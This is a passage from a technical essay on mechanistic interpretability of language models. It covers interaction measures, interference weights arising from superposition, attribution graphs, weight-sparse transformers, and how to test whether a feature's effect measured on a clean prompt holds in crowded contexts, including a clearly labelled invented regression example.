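The sign of INT also doesn't identify the cause. Three of the backup heads had negative INT, which suggests redundancy, yet their effects barely changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main copying heads. Another backup head, L10H2, had an INT of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were disabled. INT compares a head with everything else at once, so it can average over several different relationships. To find which components a head interacts with, a researcher has to disable components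 together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects.

This can also reverse conclusions about whole groups of components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known mechanism, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the mechanism is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the mechanism's outputs have been replaced.

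Models built without superposition provide a more direct test. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, reserving a separate, orthogonal subspace of the residual stream for each variable in the program (Lindner, Kramar and colleagues, *Tracr*, 2023). *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that a compiled model that reverses a sequence had only about 0.3 effective features per dimension. This is consistent with Tracr's design, since superposition requires more than 1.

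Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negligible INT in 99 of the 129 cases they examined in compiled models. In the other 30, the interactions were not negligible, even though the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. Those 30 cases are enough to show that a large INT does not imply superposition. The 99 cases fit the idea that keeping variables separate keeps their effects separate, but they are weaker evidence because compiled models differ from trained ones in other ways too. For example, compiling a model gives no reason to expect backup heads.

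The size of an interaction also depends on how the researcher divides up the activations. Ma and colleagues took the contributions of the 16 selected features and rotated them into 16 new parts that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. The network was unchanged, but the unexplained share was higher for the new parts in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 2% to 12%. An inaccurate sparse dictionary could similarly produce interactions between its features that the model's true features do not have.

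We can split the change in background into a part that the computation uses and a part that reaches the unit only because directions overlap. INT is then the sum of two terms, one for each part, and measuring INT doesn't give the terms separately. INT can be small even when both terms are large, if they have opposite signs. To estimate the second term, which comes from interference, the researcher has to vary features irrelevant to the computation while holding the relevant ones fixed.

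## Predicting effects from the weights between features

A trained model's weights, unlike its activations, stay the same from one context to the next. If researchers could use the weights to determine how strongly one feature affects another feature or an output token, they would not have to assume that an effect measured on a prompt with few active features also holds when many are active.

Suppose that feature i writes the direction wᵢ into the residual stream and that a later unit reads the direction u from it. Increasing feature i's strength by 1 then adds u · wᵢ to the later unit's input, whatever the context. This number is the virtual weight between the two. The model stores only the matrices that write to the stream and read from it, so the researcher multiplies them to find the virtual weight.

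Superposition makes this method unreliable because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are features. If 10,000 features write to a stream of 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 units read from it, there are 100 million virtual weights, but only 20 million stored numbers determine them. Training cannot set each virtual weight separately, so strengthening a useful connection also changes many useless ones. The interference described earlier passes through these unwanted connections.

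A feature's largest connections can be useless. The earlier bound on the largest of many readings implies that the largest of 4,096 random overlaps in 256 dimensions averages at most about 0.25. A researcher who lists a feature's strongest connections to 4,096 output tokens could therefore find unrelated tokens ranked above a token with a useful connection of 0.2.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered this interference in an 18-layer language model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights (the weights between features) connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if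 they are never active together on real text.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, roughly the weight the network would have without superposition. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not raise the network's loss.

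The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the whole weight is useful under the second because removing it would raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 0 and the observed weight is −0.2 but lowers the loss a little, the weight is all interference under the first definition and useful under the second.

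An interference weight is still a real connection under either definition, because it changes its target's input by exactly the amount the weight implies when its source is active. The second definition also depends on the text used to measure the loss. A weight between two features that never occur together has no effect on that loss, but it could matter when someone steers the model by switching on one feature in a context where only the other normally appears. In one toy model by Olah and colleagues, two sets of 100 features never occurred together, and the weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values.

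### Toy models and cheap measures

Olah and colleagues describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in its claims. In their main experiments, they reinterpreted the 2022 toy model of superposition as a network that tries to copy each feature to itself. The ideal virtual weights are then positive between each feature and itself and zero between different features. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs, and trained two networks from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the networks, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

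Comparing two seeds could therefore help filter out interference weights, although it requires a second trained model and a way to match the features of the two. The comparison fails when both networks settle on the same arrangement of features, because their interference weights then agree as well. Olah and colleagues had to look for settings in which this did not happen.

In the first toy model, the useful weights were also the large ones, so a simple threshold would have found them. They are harder to separate in real models, where useful and interference weights can have similar sizes. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a random circuit on 128 features through 16 dimensions. They divided the features into eight blocks and gave each possible connection within a block a 10% chance of existing, which makes about 205 useful connections out of 16,384.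 The useful and interference weights then overlapped in size. However, they could not find a setting in which the overlap lasted until training converged, so it may partly reflect unfinished training.

They then compared four cheap ways of finding the useful weights, taking as correct those whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The simplest was the size of the weight, and another was how often the connection was in use. The other two are averages that Ameisen and colleagues had applied to language models. For a source feature i with strength aᵢ, a target feature j with strength aⱼ and a virtual weight V, they are

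expected residual attribution: ERA = V × average of aᵢ, counting it as zero wherever j is inactive

target-weighted version: TWERA = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Both measures give a low score to a large weight between features that rarely occur together. In the toy model, the measures that need little compute looked much more promising when Olah and colleagues judged them by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured, rather than by how many useful weights they found. The weights they missed were mostly unimportant.

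In the language model, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated connections from the list for the game feature, but it also promoted some extremely small weights between features that are often active together. A weight of 0.02 with an average source strength of 5 scores 0.1, which is 100 times the score of a weight of 1 with an average source strength of 0.001. Both averages also miss inhibition. If feature i reliably switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero however important it is.

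### Interference weights in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a width of 256, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation layers, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added back the transcoder's error as a correction, and calculated all the virtual weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

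| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output logits | 21 |
| Input directly to features | 21 |
| Features to output logits | 17 |
| Input through an attention head to output logits | 84 |
| Input through an attention head to features | 84 |
| Pairs of inputs that set an attention score | 105 |
| Total | about 331 |

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They argue that this weight must come from superposition, because nothing would make it large if training could set each virtual weight separately. That is plausible, but the model's loss was still falling when training ended, so further training might have removed some of its useless weights.

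To find out which weights matter, they used two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p(a) is the variance of these additions when each output token counts in proportion to its probability p. A weight that raised all logits equally would have zero effectiveness, because the probabilities would not change. If the weight w leads to a single logit j and its source has strength s, the formula becomes

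effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

For example, suppose the sources of two weights both have strength 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026. The second weight is a quarter as large but about 1,300 times as effective. Because the average does not involve w, one pass over the text is enough for all weights that lead to tokens. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. For weights that lead to features, they recalculated the feature's strength without the weight, which takes more computation but shows when the weight switches a feature on or off.

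The second measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in loss when a weight is absent. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits, minus the logit of the correct token. Removing sw from logit j multiplies that token's share of the sum by e^(−sw), so the loss changes by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the correct token

Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the extra sw term never applies. The weight is positive, so the logarithm is always negative and removing the weight always lowers the loss. By the same formula, a negative weight to a token that never follows always lowers the loss, even if the weight arose by accident. A positive helpfulness therefore does not show that a weight belongs to a mechanism the model has learned.

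The "utions" weight is harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked these weights by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer among the top entries, and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The top entries were all plausible upper-case continuations.

Raw weights are not always this misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and filtering hardly changed the list. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights were to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

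A third feature, active on newlines in blocks of code, shows a different error. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Regressing one on the other gives a slope of −0.993. Both position weights are accurate, but using either alone would lead to the wrong prediction that the feature responds to a token's position. The feature gets most of its input from the surrounding code through attention, and large negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from responding to them.

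In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which is 4.94 nats better than guessing all tokens with equal probability. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0107 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.0702 nats, about 1.4% of that 4.94-nat improvement. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged performance.

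Even the 15% that remain after the larger cut are about 50 million weights, far too many to read for a model this small. A better ranking would probably not help much, because so many of the weights are helpful. Among 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 40% had negative averages, and 12.7% had no effect. If we count only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, the helpful ones still make up tens of percent.

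Most of these weights contribute very little. An estimated 2.43% of them account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But this estimate sums the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once can have a different effect. Even 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count.

Turner and colleagues suspect that individual tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing this model. Suppose the model has learned that word-ending tokens are often followed by word-beginning tokens. If there are 500 word-ending tokens and 1,000 word-beginning ones, describing this pattern token by token takes 500,000 weights, all of them helpful, while describing it by category takes one connection and a list of the tokens in each category. If they are right, much of the remaining density comes from the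 choice of units and would persist even if every interference weight were removed.

### Choosing what to predict from

Effectiveness and average attribution are good for choosing which connections to consider, but they don't give the size of an effect in a particular context. Both average over all tokens, including those where the source is inactive. A feature that adds 2 to a logit but is active on only one token in 100,000 has an average contribution of 0.00002. Effectiveness also has no sign, so it does not show whether the weight raises or lowers its target.

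Multiplying the raw weight by the feature's strength gives the size of the effect along one direct path. Predicting the total effect also requires adding the feature's other paths, including those through attention, and allowing for any normalisation. Predicting a change in probability further requires the token's probability in the crowded context. This is why the "utions" weight has a large effect on a logit but almost none on the output.

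Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem by describing a single prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. Each connection's value is the source's strength times its virtual weight on that prompt, including the paths through attention. The connections into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. The graph omits inactive features and the interference weights between them, but it includes interference from active features as part of the input each feature receives. A graph built on a clean prompt therefore leaves out the interference in the crowded context, so the researcher has to build a new graph for that context.

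The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they do not explain why a head attends to a particular token. In a passage that repeats the name "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally" again, but not that the model found it by matching the word "Aunt". This gap is serious in crowded contexts, where interference may change which positions a head attends to. A graph also leaves out features that another feature has switched off, unless the researcher adds them by hand.

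Even where these gaps do not matter, the predictions are only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change to activations in the model and its transcoder version, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the response, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

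A researcher who knows the type of text but not the exact context can look only at the weights between features that are active in that type of text. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form fewer than nine million pairs, while the full dictionary of ten million features forms a hundred trillion. In the same kind of analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that detect a 6 and a 9 as final digits promoted answers ending in 5. Arithmetic is unusually tidy, though, and ordinary prose may need many more features.

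| Basis for the prediction | Cost once a dictionary exists | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw virtual weight | Matrix products only | Ranks connections that never matter above useful ones |
| Average attribution | One pass over a large text sample | Misses inhibition and can favour tiny weights between features that often occur together |
| Effectiveness | One pass, with much more work for weights that do not lead to logits | Has no sign and mixes helpful and harmful weights at moderate values |
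| Helpfulness | Cheap for weights to logits, very expensive for others | Can hide opposite effects in different contexts |
| Attribution graph | A new graph for each prompt and considerable time to read it | Misses changes in attention and loses accuracy over several layers |

Of these measures, helpfulness best shows whether a connection helps the model on its training text, but it predicts single cases poorly. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, which is why Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens per weight to estimate the average. Both of their measures are also impractical for large models, except perhaps for weights that lead to logits. When the crowded text is available, a graph built on that text is a better basis for prediction. Otherwise, the researcher can use average attribution or effectiveness to find the relevant connections and then calculate their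 effects from the raw weights.

### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to train models with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. To find it, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the task loss low. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar general performance.

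The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 units and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues used a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict an error in long contexts. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and the model treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at two brackets and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.1 after 20 tokens but only 0.01 after 200. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all its units intact. It is encouraging that this prediction from weights held beyond short prompts, but the example also shows that a feature can lose its effect in a longer context even when directions don't overlap.

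In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes sparse weights as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. This holds if each unit represents one feature. But Gao and colleagues report that some concepts in their circuits, especially for harder tasks, were still spread over several units that also had other functions, so connections between the underlying features could still interfere.

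Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far single weights can be understood across all the training text. They had a language model write a short description of the inputs on which a weight matters, then checked each description on new text. In sparse models, 12 to 31% of weights had a description that passed this check, a higher share than in ordinary models. Most weights still lack a simple description that a researcher could use in an unfamiliar context.

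Another obstacle is the computation sparse models need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect this method to produce frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, using learned maps to link their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote. These results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

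The small circuits may also misrepresent the models they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models give smaller circuits. But the search found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", had about 10 units. In other circuits, some units responded to different things than they did in the full model. One circuit worked without any selective attention, although a head in it attended strongly to the name in the full model.

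Drori's clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches on one model, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases. A researcher who relied on such a circuit would have predicted the wrong answer after an ordinary change to the input.

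Drori attributes these failures to the search for small circuits, not to training with sparse weights. Drori's version of the search set the removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing the units at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Removing most units also shrinks the activation vector, and the final normalisation then enlarges what is left, so a few small contributions can produce the right answer. When Drori kept the normalisation as it was in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and they handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

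A circuit found this way has the same weakness as a clean prompt, since it shows what a few units do when most of the usual background is missing. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is more convincing because they tested it on the complete model, with inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

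## Testing a prediction so that interference can be told from other causes

A feature's effect can shrink, grow or change sign in a crowded context for reasons other than overlapping directions. Comparing a clean prompt with a long document shows that the prediction was wrong but not why. The researcher therefore needs to measure both how the error grows with crowding and how it changes when only the overlaps change.

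### The order of the test

The researcher first fixes the feature's direction, the layer, the token position, the size of the change and the output measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that patching results depend on the choice of prompt pair, the part of the model patched and the metric. The change should be a fixed amount, such as one unit added along the feature's direction. Setting the feature's reading to zero would remove a different amount in each context, because the reading contains interference.

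The amount added should also be close to what the model produces naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined one successful steering vector in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation for the same task, and they lost nearly all their effect when scaled down to natural length. Shih and colleagues also added vectors of the same length in other directions, which is a useful control. In Llama, only the intended direction had a large effect, but in Qwen, three others worked at least as well.

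Next, the researcher measures the effect on several clean prompts and writes down a prediction for the crowded contexts before measuring the effect there. The prediction should include a range expected to contain, say, 90% of the results. The noise and bias formulas, combined with the slope of the model's response, give a first estimate of this range. If the results from only 12 of 20 contexts fall inside it, when about 18 should, the range was too narrow even if the average was right.

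For the crowded contexts, the researcher can borrow a design from Dhara and Sheth's *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026). They kept a segment of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer to a question and put unrelated passages in front of it, excluding any that contained the answer, until the prompt reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. In a feature test, only the fixed segment would contain the feature. Adding text changes several things at once, so at each length the researcher should record the number and strength of the active features, the length of the activation vector and the attention paid to the segment.

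### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, which can shrink a feature's effect even without interference. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and their directions are exactly orthogonal. The vector then has length √k, and rescaling it to length 1 leaves each feature with a strength of 1/√k, which is 0.141 for 50 features and 0.050 for 400. In a linear model, an effect of 1.00 on a clean prompt with 50 active features would therefore fall to √(50/400), or about 0.35, on a prompt with 400.

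Predicting this drop requires knowing the overlaps between features as well as their number, because both affect the vector's length. If 400 features are active and their average overlap is 0.001, the squared length is about 560, compared with 400 if there were no overlap. Each feature's strength then falls to 31% of what it is when 50 features are active.

The intervention can change the length too. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for removing an attention head in the last layer, where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal:

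change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor therefore hides almost 40% of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros pushed S/S′ above 1 on every token they sampled, and replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 91% of tokens. They recommend either freezing the divisor or replacing the output with something other than zeros.

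There are two ways to freeze it. Freezing it at its value from the same context before the intervention removes only the change that the intervention causes. Freezing it at its value from the clean prompt also removes the shrinkage due to crowding, but puts later layers in a state that may never occur in normal use.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced layer normalisation's varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, retraining the models briefly. Estimates of each head's direct effect with a frozen divisor were off by an average of 49% of the effect's size in the original GPT-2 small, but had no error in the retrained model. A researcher could repeat the crowding series on such a model, and if the drop in the effect disappeared, normalisation would be the likely cause. A fair comparison also needs an ordinary model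 with the same amount of retraining, because retraining itself changes the model. Gradient-based estimates of patching effects did not improve without normalisation, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to the transformer's other nonlinear parts.

### Attention

An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it can see. If the token with the feature has a score that is higher by g than each of the other N − 1 tokens' scores, its weight is

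1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−g))

With an advantage of g = 5, the weight is 0.89 for 20 tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.0015 for 100,000. Keeping the weight at one half for N tokens requires g = ln(N − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

How much dilution to expect depends on the model, because some models compensate by scaling attention scores with context length, as Nakanishi (2025) proposes in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, all multiplied by γ ln N, where N is the number of tokens. As N grows, the weights flatten out if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2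 for ρ = 0.5. At γ = 1, a token's weight on itself falls from 3% at 1,000 tokens to 0.3% at 100,000. At γ = 3, it stays above 96%.

Measuring the attention weights is better than assuming them. Dhara and Sheth make the simple assumption that attention to the segment equals its share of the tokens, which would be 12.5% for 256 tokens out of 2,048, but they measured only answer accuracy. A lower weight does not always reduce the effect. If the added tokens contribute little to the head's output, the later normalisation can largely restore the output's size, as *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes.

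Interference can dilute attention by making the scores of irrelevant tokens vary. If those scores have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of their exponentials rises by a factor of 1.65, so 1,000 irrelevant tokens take as much weight as 1,650 would without noise. Freezing the attention weights would hide this form of interference along with ordinary dilution. Replacing some passages with others while keeping the number of tokens fixed controls for ordinary dilution without hiding the interference.

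### Later components and the dictionary

Another possible cause is that later components compensate for the intervention, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also reports for whole attention layers. Researchers can check for this by freezing all later components at their outputs from the run without the intervention, so that only the direct path to the output remains. If the direct effect matches the prediction but the total effect does not, the later components are responsible for the mismatch. This test does not show whether they reacted to interference in their own inputs.

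A list of compensating neurons from one prompt is little help on another. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where compensation for one head in Pythia-160M was greatest, and found that no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of them.

Saturation of the output probabilities is easier to rule out, by measuring the logit difference instead.

A feature can also seem weaker in a crowded context because the sparse dictionary has split it into several narrower features, and a different one is active there. The researcher can address this by adding up the strengths of closely related dictionary features, or by repeating the test with a direction found without the dictionary, such as the average difference between activations on texts with and without the property. The researcher should also compare the share of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct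 in clean and crowded contexts. If that share is larger in crowded contexts, some of the crowding consists of features that the dictionary has missed.

### Varying only the overlap

These controls remove one cause at a time. A more decisive test varies only how much the added features overlap with feature i, and holds fixed the token count, the length of the activation vector and the number of active features. Normalisation and attention dilution should then affect all the contexts about equally. For each context, the researcher calculates q, the interference term from the formula for the reading, summed over the added features only. If interference matters, the error should rise or fall with q, whereas the error caused by normalisation and attention dilution should not depend on it.

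For a smooth response and small q, the single-unit formula for INT gives the slope of this relationship as the size of the change in feature i times the average curvature. A zero slope shows that the interference does not change the effect, but it does not show that the directions are orthogonal, because a linear response has no curvature and so gives a zero slope even when the directions overlap. The slope can also be negative, since many responses flatten out as their input grows.

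The researcher can select suitable contexts from a large text sample or add feature directions to the activations. Adding directions gives better control but may produce combinations that never occur in text. In natural text, the features that overlap most with feature i are often related to it in meaning, and the model may have learned to combine them. The added features should therefore have no obvious connection to the output, and their overlaps with feature i should include both positive and negative values.

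Later layers may cancel part of the interference, because the features that cause it also appear in the activation vector along their own directions. To estimate how much they cancel, the researcher takes a crowded context with q near zero, adds 0.2 units of wᵢ itself and measures the effect again. No other feature accompanies this addition, so the network has nothing to cancel it with. If unrelated features with a q of 0.2 change the effect by only half as much, the network is probably removing about half of their interference.

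In the closest published precedent, *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from overlaps which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. For each direction relevant to a combination, they added up the absolute overlaps with the others and divided by the number of directions. They used the largest result as the combination's score. In small models trained on commands such as "jump twice", accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest scores.

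Their score leaves out the features' strengths and the signs of the overlaps, and they predicted whether an answer would be right, not the size of an effect. The combinations also differed in more than overlap. Concepts that a model has learned poorly could both lie close together and be hard to combine, even if interference did no harm.

Lu and colleagues also had to remove shared background from their directions, because activations clustered by prompt type and topic. Suppose two directions each consist of 0.6 units of a common background and 0.8 units of a unique part, with all three parts orthogonal. Their overlap is 0.36, all of it from the background. Subtracting each cluster's average activation before estimating the directions improved the predictions.

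### An invented data set

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher adds one unit of a feature to a clean prompt with 50 active features, and the logit difference rises by 1.00. The researcher predicts the same effect in eight crowded contexts, each with 2,000 tokens, 400 active features and the same activation length.

| Context | q | Measured effect | Error (measured minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
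| A | −0.40 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Because the values of q average zero, the regression slope is the sum of q times the error, divided by the sum of q². That is 0.88/0.60 = 1.47. The intercept is the mean error, −0.60. The fitted line is

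error = −0.60 + 1.47q

The fitted line explains 91% of the variance in the errors. The 95% confidence interval is 1.00 to 1.93 for the slope and −0.73 to −0.47 for the intercept.

The slope means that an increase of 0.1 in q raises the effect by about 0.15. Interference therefore accounts for most of the differences between these contexts. It does not account for the average drop of 0.60, because q averages zero and the regression line predicts an effect of only 0.40 when q is zero.

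Normalisation alone would reduce a linear effect to 0.35, which is close to 0.40. But the slope shows that the response is not linear, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Repeating the measurements with the divisor frozen at its clean value would help settle this.

A slope between −0.1 and 0.1 would have meant that even a q of 0.4 changed the effect by no more than 0.04. An interval from −1.5 to 1.5 would have been inconclusive. To narrow such an interval, the researcher can add contexts or choose ones with more extreme values of q. Doubling the spread of q narrows the interval as much as using four times as many contexts.

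### When the overlaps are wrong

Random errors in the estimates of q bias the regression slope toward zero. Suppose each of the 400 overlaps in a context has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is less than the size of a typical random overlap at a width of 4,096. With all features at strength 1, these errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.2 in q. If the true q values have a variance of 0.075, as in the example, the fitted slope will on average be about 0.075/(0.075 + 0.04), or 65%, of the true slope. A true slope of 1.47 would appear as 0.96.

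Faulty dictionaries also produce systematic errors. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, a common kind of sparse dictionary, on artificial data with known, orthogonal features. When they allowed too few dictionary features to be active at once, each learned direction mixed its own feature with positive components of features that tended to occur with it and negative components of features that tended not to.

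Suppose A and B are orthogonal but often occur together, and the dictionary's direction for B contains 0.2 units of A for every unit of B. That direction's overlap with A is then 0.196. Twenty features like B, each at strength 1, would give A a q of 3.9 when the true value is 0. These false q values flatten the slope if the twenty features have no influence on the effect, but if they influence it for reasons unrelated to overlap, the regression can show interference that does not exist.

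A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still mix features together. In one experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit on active features. They suggest training dictionaries with different limits and comparing the average absolute overlap between directions within each dictionary, which was lowest at the correct limit in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply below about 200 active features per token, while many public dictionaries use fewer than 100. The measure is better at identifying limits that are too low than at finding the best one. If the regression slope changes a lot between two reasonable dictionaries, the estimates of q are not good enough for the test.

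Directions from labelled examples need a similar check. The simplest is to estimate each direction twice, from separate halves of the data. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports overlaps of at least 0.91 between the two halves for most of its directions, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for some image directions. The halves also should not share irrelevant properties. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions in a speech model to the use of the same speakers for each emotion. With separate speakers, two estimates of the anger direction overlapped at 0.65, and anger and surprise overlapped at 0.60, so the data barely distinguished the two emotions.

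### Reporting the error and measuring again

A useful report gives the mean error, the spread across contexts, the number of sign changes and the range of contexts tested. For the invented data, it could read:

> Adding one unit of the feature raised the logit difference by 1.00 on the clean prompt and by 0.40 on average in eight crowded contexts. The mean error was −0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across contexts. The effect changed sign in two of the eight. All contexts had 2,000 tokens and 400 active features, with q between −0.4 and 0.4.

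Subtracting the mean error of 0.60 from every prediction would still leave individual predictions far off, as the standard deviation shows. The rate of sign changes also needs a confidence interval, since two in eight contexts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Even zero sign changes in 30 contexts would only rule out rates above roughly 10%. The sample size is the number of independent contexts, because tokens from the same document share most of their interference.

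Correcting the clean figure with the regression helps when the context is similar to those tested. For a new context with q = 0.25, the corrected prediction is 0.77, with a 95% range of 0.37 to 1.17 for a single context. Without knowing q, the best prediction is the average, 0.40, with a range of −0.73 to 1.53.

If the target context is available, however, measuring the effect there takes only two runs of the model, one with the change and one without. This is usually less work than estimating hundreds of overlaps, and it automatically includes normalisation, attention and compensation. Measurement is better when the correction is as large as the effect, when the sign is uncertain, or when the context is longer or more crowded than any tested. A single measurement applies only to that exact text, so the researcher should repeat it on several variants if the wording may change. Correction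 remains useful when there are too many contexts to measure, or when the prediction must be made before the context is known.

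## What tests outside clean prompts have found

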